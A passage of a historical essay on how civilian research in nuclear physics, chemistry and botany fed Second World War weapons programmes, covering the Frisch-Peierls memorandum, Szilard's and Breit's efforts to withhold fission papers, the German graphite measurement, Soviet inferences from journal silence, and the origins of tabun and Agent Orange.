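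On 17 April 1942 Seaborg boarded a train with the world's supply of plutonium in his briefcase, bound for Chicago, where Fermi's group was trying to build a reactor. Cyclotrons contributed to the plutonium bomb by making enough of the element for chemists to study years before any reactor could supply it. They could not make nearly enough for a weapon, which required the production reactors and chemical plants at Hanford, in Washington State. Like Oak Ridge, Hanford was built without a full-scale pilot plant. For uranium, the production machinery itself was developed from the cyclotron's magnet.

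Weapons work took instruments away from other research. Lawrence had built the 60-inch cyclotron for medicine, but during the war it made plutonium for Chicago and was used to test how neutrons affect graphite. Berkeley shut it down for decontamination and repair in July 1944, after 20,000 hours of continuous running.

### Skills learned on other problems

Radiochemists spent the 1930s learning to identify substances in amounts too small to see or weigh. Hahn and Strassmann needed this skill to recognise barium, and Seaborg's group needed it to work out the chemistry of plutonium from traces. Arthur Wahl, a member of the group, worked on the process that Seaborg used in the summer of 1942 to isolate the first amount large enough to weigh. These chemists had learned their trade outside any arms programme, by sorting out the products of nuclear reactions, mostly because they wanted to know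 what the products were.

Dunning also moved from physics research to weapons work. Anderson (1989), in *John Ray Dunning*, writes that Dunning worked almost exclusively on neutrons from 1932, when he was twenty-five. This work led to the first American demonstration of the energy that fission releases, and then to his idea that enriched uranium would make a chain reaction practical. By 1942 he was developing a way to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, which eventually cost even more than the calutrons.

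A small group of experienced people at Berkeley Lab made it possible to staff a large project. Before the war, its whole staff posed for a photograph inside the frame of the 60-inch magnet. By the lab's own figures, it employed 826 people and 65 guards in May 1943, and nearly 1,200 people in June 1944. Up to 200 of its staff moved to Oak Ridge to get the racetracks working. Others, including McMillan, Luis Alvarez, Emilio Segrè and Robert Wilson, went to Los Alamos. Most of the people who worked on the calutrons had never done research on nuclei and learned what they needed from the few who had.

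### Two foreigners with time to think

In Britain, security rules helped steer two physicists towards the bomb. Otto Frisch, who had explained fission with Meitner, moved to the University of Birmingham in the summer of 1939. Rudolf Peierls, a theorist from Berlin, was already there. Their head of department, Mark Oliphant, was running secret radar research, which the authorities would not let men from enemy countries join. Peierls became a British subject in February 1940, but according to *1940–45*, a chapter in an edition of his letters, limits on his research kept causing problems throughout the first year of the war. Both men could work on uranium because few people in Britain thought it mattered for the war.

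Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, describes how Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of U-235. In the autumn of 1939 Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass of a pure fissionable isotope, without putting in any numbers, because physicists knew the necessary quantities only roughly. Around February 1940 Frisch asked him what would happen with a large piece of pure U-235. They put their estimates into the formula and got about 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, or 77 times as much. Their figure was too low mainly because they overestimated how readily U-235 splits. Reed nevertheless judges their analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024).

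In a memorandum in March, they concluded that a bomb was possible, and that it could match 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy the centre of a large city. They said that no structure could resist it, and that the only answer to a German bomb would be the threat of using another. They also warned that its radioactivity would probably kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

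The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* also explains why Frisch and Peierls were worried about Germany: "all the theoretical data bearing on this problem are published". This is strong evidence about the role of open research, because it comes from the two people who had just concluded that a bomb was feasible. To reach that conclusion they had needed only Bohr's identification of U-235, Peierls's own formula and enough training to combine them, and none of this was secret.

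Oliphant passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the government. Linda Hall Library reports that Britain's existing committee on atomic energy was about to disband. A new committee under George P. Thomson first met on 10 April 1940 and later became known as the MAUD Committee. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not join, but Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants. The University of Birmingham says they were not allowed to see their memorandum again once the government had classified it.

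The committee commissioned research at four universities and at Imperial Chemical Industries. According to *The British Mission*, by the end of the year no findings had contradicted the prediction that a bomb was possible, and isotope separation on an industrial scale looked feasible. The committee's July 1941 report concluded that about ten kilograms of U-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in roughly two years, as summarised in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Britain's Early Input* (2014).

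The American uranium committee had done little since 1939. When Oliphant flew to Washington in August 1941 to ask why nobody had responded to the British findings, he found that its chairman, Lyman Briggs, had locked the papers in his safe. Oliphant then approached people who might act, including Lawrence. Berkeley Lab credits the British estimate with convincing Lawrence that his method could produce a weapon. Two physicists had made that estimate partly because they were shut out of other war work, and it became a reason to rebuild a cyclotron in California.

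### Refusing, leaving and staying

People who disliked the move toward weapons could withhold their own time and skill, but they could not take back their papers or what they had taught colleagues.

Meitner was invited in 1943 to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos. Her reply, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", appears on many websites, including the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project*. Today in Science History traces it to Sime's 1996 biography, *Lise Meitner: A Life in Physics*. Frisch's memoir doesn't quote the words, but it confirms that she refused. He writes that she hoped until the end that the bomb would prove impossible, though she feared all along that it could be built.

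Meitner's refusal to work on the bomb probably made no difference to it. Anyone could read her explanation of fission, and Frisch, who knew it as well as she did, went to Los Alamos. She was 64 and had done little on fission since 1939. The project lost an excellent experimental physicist, but it had plenty of others by then. Because she refused, her only contribution to the weapon was research she had done before anyone was building one.

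Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the bomb and then left the project. He had come to Liverpool in 1939 to study neutron scattering with James Chadwick's cyclotron. The idea of a nuclear weapon horrified him. But by November he was so afraid of a German one that he asked Chadwick for permission to investigate, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He reached Los Alamos in early 1944.

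*Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article by Joseph Rotblat, gives two reasons why he left the bomb project. Groves had said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, and towards the end of that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own project. Rotblat qualified his report of Groves's remark with "whatever his exact words", though people often quote it as if someone had written it down at the time.

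Rotblat may also have been partly pushed out, according to an argument by his biographer, Andrew Brown, that Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves was in a dispute with the British about French scientists on the project, and it suited Chadwick to remove everyone who was not British from the British team. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. He asked to leave about eight months after the dinner, which also suggests that the news about Germany mattered more to him than what Groves had said. None of this shows that his objections were insincere.

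Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, and the first test came less than seven months later. There is no sign that his absence delayed it. The British effort had already used his early research in Liverpool, and his colleagues stayed. He later recalled that the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some wanted to end the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The project might have slowed if many of them had left together, but according to CERN Courier, few people at the laboratory asked whether they should continue.

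Leaving changed Rotblat's later work much more. He concluded that "even pure research soon finds applications of one kind or another", and moved into medical physics to have some control over what those applications would be. The change wasn't immediate, and according to Brown, he kept teaching nuclear physics for several years to students he knew would join Britain's atomic programme.

Otto Hahn stayed in Berlin as director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry and took part in Germany's fission project throughout the war. His institute studied neutrons, isotope separation, elements heavier than uranium and fission products, and it kept almost all of the results secret. After the war he described this work as fundamental research that was openly published and had no military relevance. It was indeed close to what he had done before 1939, but the army was now interested in the results.

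Hahn's best-known remark on the subject comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. He said that he "would have sabotaged the war" if he had been in a position to. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains why such remarks need to be read with caution. The recordings are gone, and only an incomplete transcript survives, mostly in English translation. The speakers were also coming to terms with Hiroshima and with their own past. Hahn's remark is evidence of how he felt, or wanted to appear, in 1945, but not that he held anything back while running the institute.

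If Hahn had refused to take part, Germany would probably still have had no bomb, and the project would still have had most of its physicists. The historian Mark Walker, whose account Physics Today calls definitive, found that German officials and scientists did not expect a nuclear weapon in time for the war, which they thought they would win quickly, so they never built anything like Oak Ridge or Hanford. Max von Laue was the only one of the ten men at Farm Hall who had never worked on the project, so a leading physicist in Germany could stay out, but his absence made no visible difference to the outcome.

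## Withholding results: the physicists' attempt at secrecy, 1939–1940

Physicists who wanted to keep a result from weapon builders had to act before it was published, because a published paper can't be taken back. Szilard tried for years to persuade his colleagues to withhold such results. He failed in 1939, when the dispute was over whether to publish the number of neutrons a fission releases. In 1940 American physicists began to censor themselves and withheld several results that bore more directly on a bomb.

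### A secret patent

Szilard applied for a British patent on the neutron chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone knew of fission. He persuaded the government to keep it secret, warning that the idea might lead to "explosive bodies" thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Weart sees this as an attempt at control, since a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict how others used his work.

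Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gives a different explanation in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). He thinks Szilard mainly wanted officials to notice the idea. British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown, and military and technical experts were sure to see such a patent and might then pay for research. On this view, Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans.

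Whichever he intended, the patent contained little worth hiding, because nobody yet knew of a reaction that would sustain the chain. Szilard was thinking of something like artificial radioactivity, and he relied partly on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons. Wellerstein finds it understandable that people in 1934 took Szilard for a crank.

In 1935 Szilard proposed a broader arrangement to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, under which nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted patents for the money, and even those who worried most about the social effects of science believed that secrecy corrupted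 science.

### Columbia agrees to wait

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 while visiting Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist, in Princeton. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls wanting to reach Fermi and Joliot at once, because they were the most likely to look for neutrons from fission. But he got soaked in the rain and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. By the time he recovered, Fermi had talked about a possible chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington.

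Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the subject should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

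Szilard turned next to Paris. He had seen a telegram, opened by mistake at Columbia, with the words "Joliot's experiments secret", and took it to mean that Joliot was working on fission. Weart thinks he misread it, because it was addressed to a visitor who had left Paris before Joliot began such experiments. But Joliot was working on fission by then, as Szilard had guessed. The two men already knew each other. Joliot (1937) had offered Szilard the use of a new high-voltage tube in Paris for an experiment.

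On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and that this might lead to bombs that would be very dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. They had not decided, but he would send a cable if they did, and he invited Joliot's opinion.

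Szilard's letter to Joliot was a weak way to open a negotiation, because he had no post at Columbia and presented the letter as a mere precaution, to help Joliot understand a cable that might never come. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for a refugee colleague, but he did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team waited some weeks for the cable, concluded that the Americans had dropped the idea, and published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

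The Columbia groups finished writing up the same discovery on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, argued with Fermi in Washington about whether to publish them. Fermi believed that publishing was a basic duty of science. But after a long discussion, he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He then arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

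The agreement held only until they heard that the French paper was out. Fermi now saw no reason for secrecy. Szilard answered that the French had shown only that fission releases some neutrons, and that the important figure, the number per fission, was still unpublished. He also thought silence would give the Americans leverage, because they would know Joliot's results while he did not know theirs, and he would eventually have to join them in withholding results. Fermi was not persuaded, but agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

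### The cables of March and April

While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends tried to get everyone else to agree. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Halban's, signed a telegram to him on 31 March. Under the proposal, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing until it was clear that no harm would follow. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Recording the dates dealt with the most obvious objection, that a physicist who kept quiet would lose the credit.

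The plan drew more support than its organisers had reason to expect. Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, and Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft promised to support the plan, and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing. In Washington, a group at the Carnegie Institution agreed to hold back future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper, was also part of the plan.

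The French answered around 5 April. They called the proposal very reasonable but said it came too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. They also pointed out that the cable Szilard promised in February had never arrived. Szilard replied that the Carnegie paper was harmless and that the group had since promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay their own papers. Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

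Weart reconstructs the French reasoning from later interviews and testimony. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues also expected others to overtake them if they waited, and they needed to be first with new results to raise money for developing atomic power. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Even if every laboratory did, they doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

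The French were acting partly on bad information. They thought they had many competitors, but only one other group was doing a similar experiment, and that group was offering to wait. They did not know that Fermi had agreed to a delay, and Weart thinks a letter from him or Bohr might have made the scheme more believable.

The news from America was wrong too. In February the news agency Science Service had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments release seconds after a fission, and they were too few to sustain a chain reaction. On 16 March the agency described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. Joliot's team had very probably read this, and would have taken it to mean that the secret was out and that they were losing credit for the discovery.

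Joliot gave a shorter explanation in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons. But he said his own only reasons were that others were working on the question and that scientific journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained clearly how much energy was at stake. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory able to do the work.

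Joliot would naturally leave rivalry and money out of his explanation for refusing, and his colleagues remembered both as motives. But his condition was also a serious objection to the plan, because Szilard meant to leave out the dictatorships, whose physicists could count neutrons themselves.

Pegram decided after some days to publish, without knowing how many people outside France had agreed to the plan. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, he was also relying on a mistake. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, knew about the Columbia experiments. Rabi took this as proof that the news had spread, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence, and Goldhaber spoke freely to Rabi because Rabi belonged to the Columbia group. Rabi also warned Szilard that he was alone at Columbia in wanting secrecy and that his position there would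 become impossible. Szilard gave in, and the papers came out in April.

The physicists came close to an agreement, and Weart writes that the effort came "within an inch of success", but an agreement would not have hidden fission from Germany, where physicists had the March papers and could repeat the experiments. It would probably have mainly kept German physicists from seeing the alarming French estimate of April, which helped scientists get their governments' attention. British physicists might still have received the estimate in manuscript, so a few months' delay could have favoured Britain.

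In July Szilard wrote to Joliot that nobody had yet raised "the really dangerous questions". If anyone did, he wrote, physicists might still be able to stop certain kinds of publication and set up "a sort of second line of defense".

### Four papers that stayed in the drawer

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans were still free to publish, and Szilard hoped that the new uranium committee under Briggs would change that. He suggested to Briggs that young physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves be compensated for not publishing, perhaps with higher salaries. The committee did not act on the suggestion. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists organise their own censorship if they thought it necessary.

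Szilard had by then begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon, with detailed calculations showing that a reactor would probably work, and asked Tate not to print it. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had heard nothing from Washington for months and decided to threaten to publish the paper unless the government asked him not to and did something about uranium. In March Einstein wrote to Alexander Sachs, the economist who had taken his first letter to Roosevelt, that the work would appear in print unless it was held up. Sachs wrote to the President, and the committee met again.

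In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, though it was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also just used graphite bought with the government's first $6,000 to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It absorbs very few, which made graphite a promising moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had changed his mind about secrecy since 1939, and he asked Fermi not to publish.

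The fourth paper was Turner's, on how a reactor could turn U-238 into a new fissionable element. He sent it to Szilard at the end of May. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official secrecy system existed, though none did. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of the possibility Turner described, so it was reasonable to think someone in Germany might learn of it from the paper.

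Then the issue of 15 June appeared with a letter from McMillan and Abelson reporting the discovery of neptunium, the first step in the chain Turner had described. They were studying new elements and had not connected them with the fission problem. Nobody had asked them to wait, because Szilard's method depended on his knowing who was about to publish and talking to them first. It could not prevent publication of a dangerous result if he didn't know about it and the researchers didn't recognise the danger.

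### Why Breit succeeded

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had a better method, which was to ask the editors of scientific journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. He had talked at length with Szilard and Wigner about secrecy, and around the beginning of June 1940 he raised it at a meeting of the National Research Council, the part of the National Academy of Sciences that advises on research. Some members were sceptical, but the council set up a committee on publications and made Breit chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. He then wrote to the editors without waiting for further authority.

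Breit's committee circulated each paper by mail. It released those it thought harmless and limited the others to a small number of researchers. Authors kept their priority because Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note thanking the authors for their public spirit. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research, without any government involvement.

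Breit's procedure was close to the one Joliot had turned down. Authors would submit their work as usual, colleagues would read it in manuscript, and the journals would print it later. But Breit wrote as an officer of the National Academy, while Szilard had written from a hotel near Columbia. Breit also went to the editors, so he did not need to know what every physicist in the country was doing or persuade each one separately. Someone would now read a paper like McMillan and Abelson's for its bearing on fission before it was printed.

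The war made agreement much easier. German troops were chasing what remained of the French army, and Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Rivalry mattered less because, by June 1940, physicists in the other leading countries had already stopped publishing on fission. Americans who delayed publication in 1939 had risked losing credit for a discovery to physicists in Paris. The protests over the neptunium letter, some of them from Britain, also helped bring about agreement.

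The system was in place when Seaborg's group discovered plutonium. According to a review in *Inference* of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the group sent the *Physical Review* two letters about the new element, but the details did not appear until after the war.

### Would the carbon measurement have helped Germany?

The best-known argument for the value of this secrecy is Weart's 1976 claim that if Fermi had published his carbon measurement, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. With Fermi's result, they might have built a graphite reactor and made plutonium.

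*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2025) challenges the German part of this story. It translates 13 documents, mostly wartime German reports, compares the German and American experiments, and recalculates the results with modern data and a computer simulation of neutrons moving through graphite.

The quantity at issue is carbon's capture cross section, which expresses the chance that a nucleus will absorb a passing neutron as if it were the area of a target. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and carbon's value is a few thousandths of a barn, or millibarns. Both sides found it indirectly, by letting slow neutrons wander through a large block of graphite and measuring how far they got. If N is the number of atoms per unit volume and L the diffusion length, a measure of that distance, then

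capture = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²).

Scattering here is the cross section for a neutron to bounce off a nucleus without being absorbed. The experimenters had to take its value from earlier work, and that value was about a fifth too low. Because scattering is in the denominator of the fraction, the error made the capture figure too high.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did the German experiment in Heidelberg in January 1941. They measured an absorption of 9.2 millibarns in graphite from the firm Siemens. They then burned some of the graphite, measured how much the impurities in the ash absorbed, and subtracted 1.7 millibarns for them, which left 7.5 for carbon itself. Heisenberg had predicted 3. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could work only below 7.8, so Bothe concluded that graphite was hardly usable.

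Park and colleagues correct the total for Siemens graphite to about 7.7 millibarns. They then check this against an analysis by Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen, who a few months after Bothe's experiment found about 7 boron atoms and 0.1 cadmium atoms per million in the same graphite. Boron captures neutrons extremely well. Using the paper's value of 619 barns for boron and a reference value of 2,520 for cadmium, the contributions are

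3.15 (carbon) + 4.33 (boron) + 0.25 (cadmium) ≈ 7.7 millibarns.

The two methods agree, so Bothe had measured his graphite fairly well. His main error was to attribute neutron absorption by boron to the carbon. Heisenberg later blamed air trapped between the blocks, but 1% of air would have raised the total to 17.7 millibarns.

Bothe missed the boron because much of it escapes as a gas when graphite burns, leaving too little in the ash. Chemists worked out the mechanism only in the 1950s. Fermi met the same puzzle that month, when the ash of an American graphite absorbed less than half as many neutrons as the graphite's boron content implied. Szilard guessed that the boron was evaporating, but the physicist at the company that had analysed the graphite dismissed the idea for much the same reasons as Bothe.

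The Americans had cleaner graphite. The table gives the corrected figures from Park and colleagues. Carbon itself accounts for about 3.2 millibarns of each total.

| Graphite | Total capture (millibarns) | Due to impurities |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| AGX, an ordinary American grade | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Speer, from especially pure Pennsylvania coke | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 4.1 | 0.9 |

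Manufacturers make graphite from coke, and the purest coke comes from petroleum. Hotter furnaces drive off most impurities but not boron, so the maker has to start with coke that contains little of it. The Speer company had found such coke at a nearby oil refinery. In May 1942 a test pile built with Speer's graphite reached a k of 0.995, just short of a self-sustaining reaction. The physicists then got the highest war priority for National Carbon, a much larger manufacturer, to make 250 tons of better graphite.

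Germany had nothing comparable. Siemens had used imported American petroleum coke until the shipments stopped in January 1940, and then had to use worse materials. The steel industry also badly needed coke. In a February 1942 review, the German Army acknowledged that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample, but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. It wanted only work that would matter in the war, and handed the project to a civilian ministry. Park and colleagues therefore see the rejection of graphite as a rational decision about materials and priorities.

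This evidence makes Weart's claim much weaker. By the time the Army made its decision, the Germans had learned about the boron without Fermi's help. The shipments of American coke had ended before Fermi made his measurement, so publishing it would not have let Siemens stock up. Fermi got 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value for pure carbon, but his graphite was impure and should have given a higher figure. Park and colleagues think he almost certainly got the right value by mistake.

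I would not dismiss the claim entirely, though.

A published value of 3.0 would have matched Heisenberg's prediction and given Bothe a strong reason to suspect his graphite a year before the Army's review. American manufacturers also told Szilard in early 1941 that boron-free graphite would take more research than they cared to do, but the Americans kept looking, and Fermi's low figure gave them some reason to. German physicists with the same figure might have searched harder for purer carbon. In March 1942, just after the review, Hanle did find a sugar with almost no boron. But producing hundreds of tons of pure graphite would have been much harder than finding a pure sample of sugar, and Park and colleagues note that a reactor built with the Siemens product would have been impractically large.

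Weart also suggested that the number could have redirected Soviet physicists, who at first did not seriously consider carbon, and French and British physicists, who favoured heavy water. The German evidence does not show whether he was right about those countries.

### What the silence gave away

Secrecy can reveal information, because people notice when a busy field goes quiet. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak were measuring fission in uranium when their detector kept registering it after they removed the neutron source. They had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit. American physicists did not respond to the discovery, so Flerov had particular reason to notice their silence. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, as later saying that this silence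 helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Flerov joined the armed forces after the German invasion in 1941 and kept trying to follow the research on uranium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly published articles on the subject, had stopped. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. He wrote to Kurchatov, to the official in charge of science at the State Defence Committee, and finally to Stalin.

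*Georgy Flerov*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, dates Flerov's letter to Stalin to 1942. In it, Flerov called for a meeting on nuclear research and warned that when the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work in the Soviet Union. The passage the museum quotes does not mention journals, and the museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

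On 28 September 1942, the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume, in a decree available from the Wilson Center as *On the Organisation of Work on Uranium* (1942). Stalin had sources besides Flerov's inference from the missing journal articles, including spies, who could report far more. The Wilson Center's introduction to a letter from Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, attributes the start of the programme both to Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports about the Anglo-American project.

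Soviet scientists had also proposed military work before the silence alarmed Flerov. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued that a chain reaction was possible in U-235, citing recent research that was mostly published abroad. The open papers had therefore given Soviet physicists the idea of a weapon, and the later silence gave them a reason to think that someone else was pursuing it. Censors who begin after a field has become exciting risk alerting others in this way. They can reduce the risk by letting harmless papers through, as Breit's committee did, but a specialist could still notice which subjects were missing.

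### What Szilard achieved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned an investigation of whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* summarises Katja Grace's conclusions. She found that his patent neither kept the idea secret in any useful sense nor interested the military. His campaign against publication was more successful, as he got many sensitive results withheld and seems to have encouraged others to withhold theirs. Grace judges that he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", that is, on average over the ways events might have gone. But this may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

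That judgement fits the graphite evidence. In the spring of 1940 nobody in New York knew that Germany lacked clean coke or that its army would lose interest. Fermi lost some credit by withholding his graphite measurement, but doing so might have denied an enemy a reactor. It was a sensible precaution, even if it turned out to protect very little. Withholding Turner's paper is perhaps the better example, because the paper contained an idea whose logic a German physicist could have tested without any special materials. Even so, making plutonium would have required a reactor, which Germany never completed.

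Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's campaign mattered mainly because it got physicists thinking concretely about security and led to lasting institutions. Individual restraint turned into review by journals, then into secrecy under civilian government agencies, and by 1943 into military secrecy. The people who set up the early stages thought of them as temporary, and even the Army's planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

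## Weapons from civilian research in chemistry, botany, nuclear energy and mathematics

Physicists in New York and Paris argued about whether to keep their results from weapon builders, but a decree required German inventors to report anything with military potential. A chemist looking for insecticides had obeyed it well before anyone knew of fission. His work and four other cases, from botany, nuclear energy and mathematics, help to distinguish the common features of the fission story from those that depended on the circumstances of 1939.

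### Insecticides and nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader developed insecticides for IG Farben, the largest German chemical company. He hoped to make progress against world hunger, according to Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Gerhard Schrader*. From 1935 he made one new compound after another. According to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, the early ones were not very poisonous, but on 23 December 1936 he made one that killed insects at extremely low concentrations. It was also extremely dangerous to people. A small laboratory accident made Schrader and an assistant ill, and no farmer could have used it safely.

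Schrader named it tabun and reported it to the Army Weapons Office in Berlin, as the decree required. Jeffrey Lockwood, who wrote a history of insects as weapons, thinks he understood its strategic importance. The army had him demonstrate tabun in 1937, made the work secret and moved him to a new laboratory, where he discovered sarin, another nerve agent, in 1938. Factory production of tabun began in 1942. (The Collaborative also credits Schrader with soman, but Richard Kuhn, a Nobel laureate doing research for the army, discovered that one in 1944.)

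The decree brought tabun to the army's attention, as letters from worried or ambitious physicists brought fission to the attention of officials. Harteck and Groth wrote to the War Office in 1939, and if they had kept quiet, officials might have taken months longer to notice uranium. Under the decree, the army could learn of tabun without following the insecticide literature or depending on anyone's initiative. Such a compound would have stayed hidden from the army only if the chemist broke the law or failed to recognize its military use.

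Reporting the discovery to the army also kept it out of the journals. The Allies learned of the German nerve agents only in 1945, when they captured stocks of them. British chemists had worked on related compounds during the war but found only much weaker ones, so Schrader's work probably gave Germany a lead of several years. In fission research, by contrast, teams in Paris and New York reached their results within days of each other.

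Germany never used its nerve agents against the Allies. Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, later said he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too, because much of the underlying chemistry was in the open literature. If his account is right, published research helped deter an attack by making Germany overestimate its enemies. But Iraq used tabun and sarin against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s.

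After the war Schrader went back to insecticides at Bayer, one of the companies that succeeded IG Farben. Farmers used several of his later products for decades.

### Soybeans and defoliants

Arthur Galston was a doctoral student in plant biology at the University of Illinois in 1943. Most soybean varieties grown in the state flowered too late to set pods before the frost. He wanted to make them flower sooner, and found a chemical that did. According to The World's *Chemical Bio-ethics* (2013), he warned in the paper reporting this that too much of the chemical would make the leaves fall off.

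The American military sprayed the defoliant Agent Orange over much of South Vietnam two decades later, and many accounts trace it to Galston. Chou writes in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)* that Galston's dissertation led others to develop Agent Orange. The University of Illinois' *Arthur W. Galston* (2004) gives a more careful account, describing it as modelled "in part" on his compound.

Even "in part" may be an overstatement. *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon* (Meselson, 2017) traces the defoliants to a different line of research. In 1880 the Darwins reported that a grass seedling bends towards light because "some influence" passes down from its tip. Botanists later identified the influence as a growth hormone and found that high doses kill plants. In 1941 Ezra Kraus, who chaired the botany department at the University of Chicago, suggested using such substances as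 selective weedkillers and began testing candidates.

Within days of the United States entering the war, Kraus wrote to a committee that advised the War Department on biological warfare. He proposed developing chemicals to destroy Japan's rice crops and to strip forests that hid military depots. Galston had not yet finished his thesis. Agent Orange was a mixture of two weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, neither of which was Galston's compound. Researchers in Britain and the United States had independently discovered that 2,4-D kills weeds, so the Army would very probably have had it without the work of any one botanist.

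The Army could have found Galston's published result through its own search, without his help or knowledge. In 1944 the Chemical Warfare Service began screening chemicals at Camp Detrick in Maryland, and by late 1945 it had tested about a thousand on food crops. But Detrick was mainly interested in killing crops and did little on defoliation, and Kraus had already suggested both. Galston may have supplied a useful hint, but nothing in Meselson's chronology suggests that the programme needed it.

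Kraus had been working on weeds and saw a military use for the chemicals involved. He had no legal duty to report it but volunteered it in a memo, much as Szilard had done with fission. His department was around the corner from the stands where Fermi's group built the first reactor.

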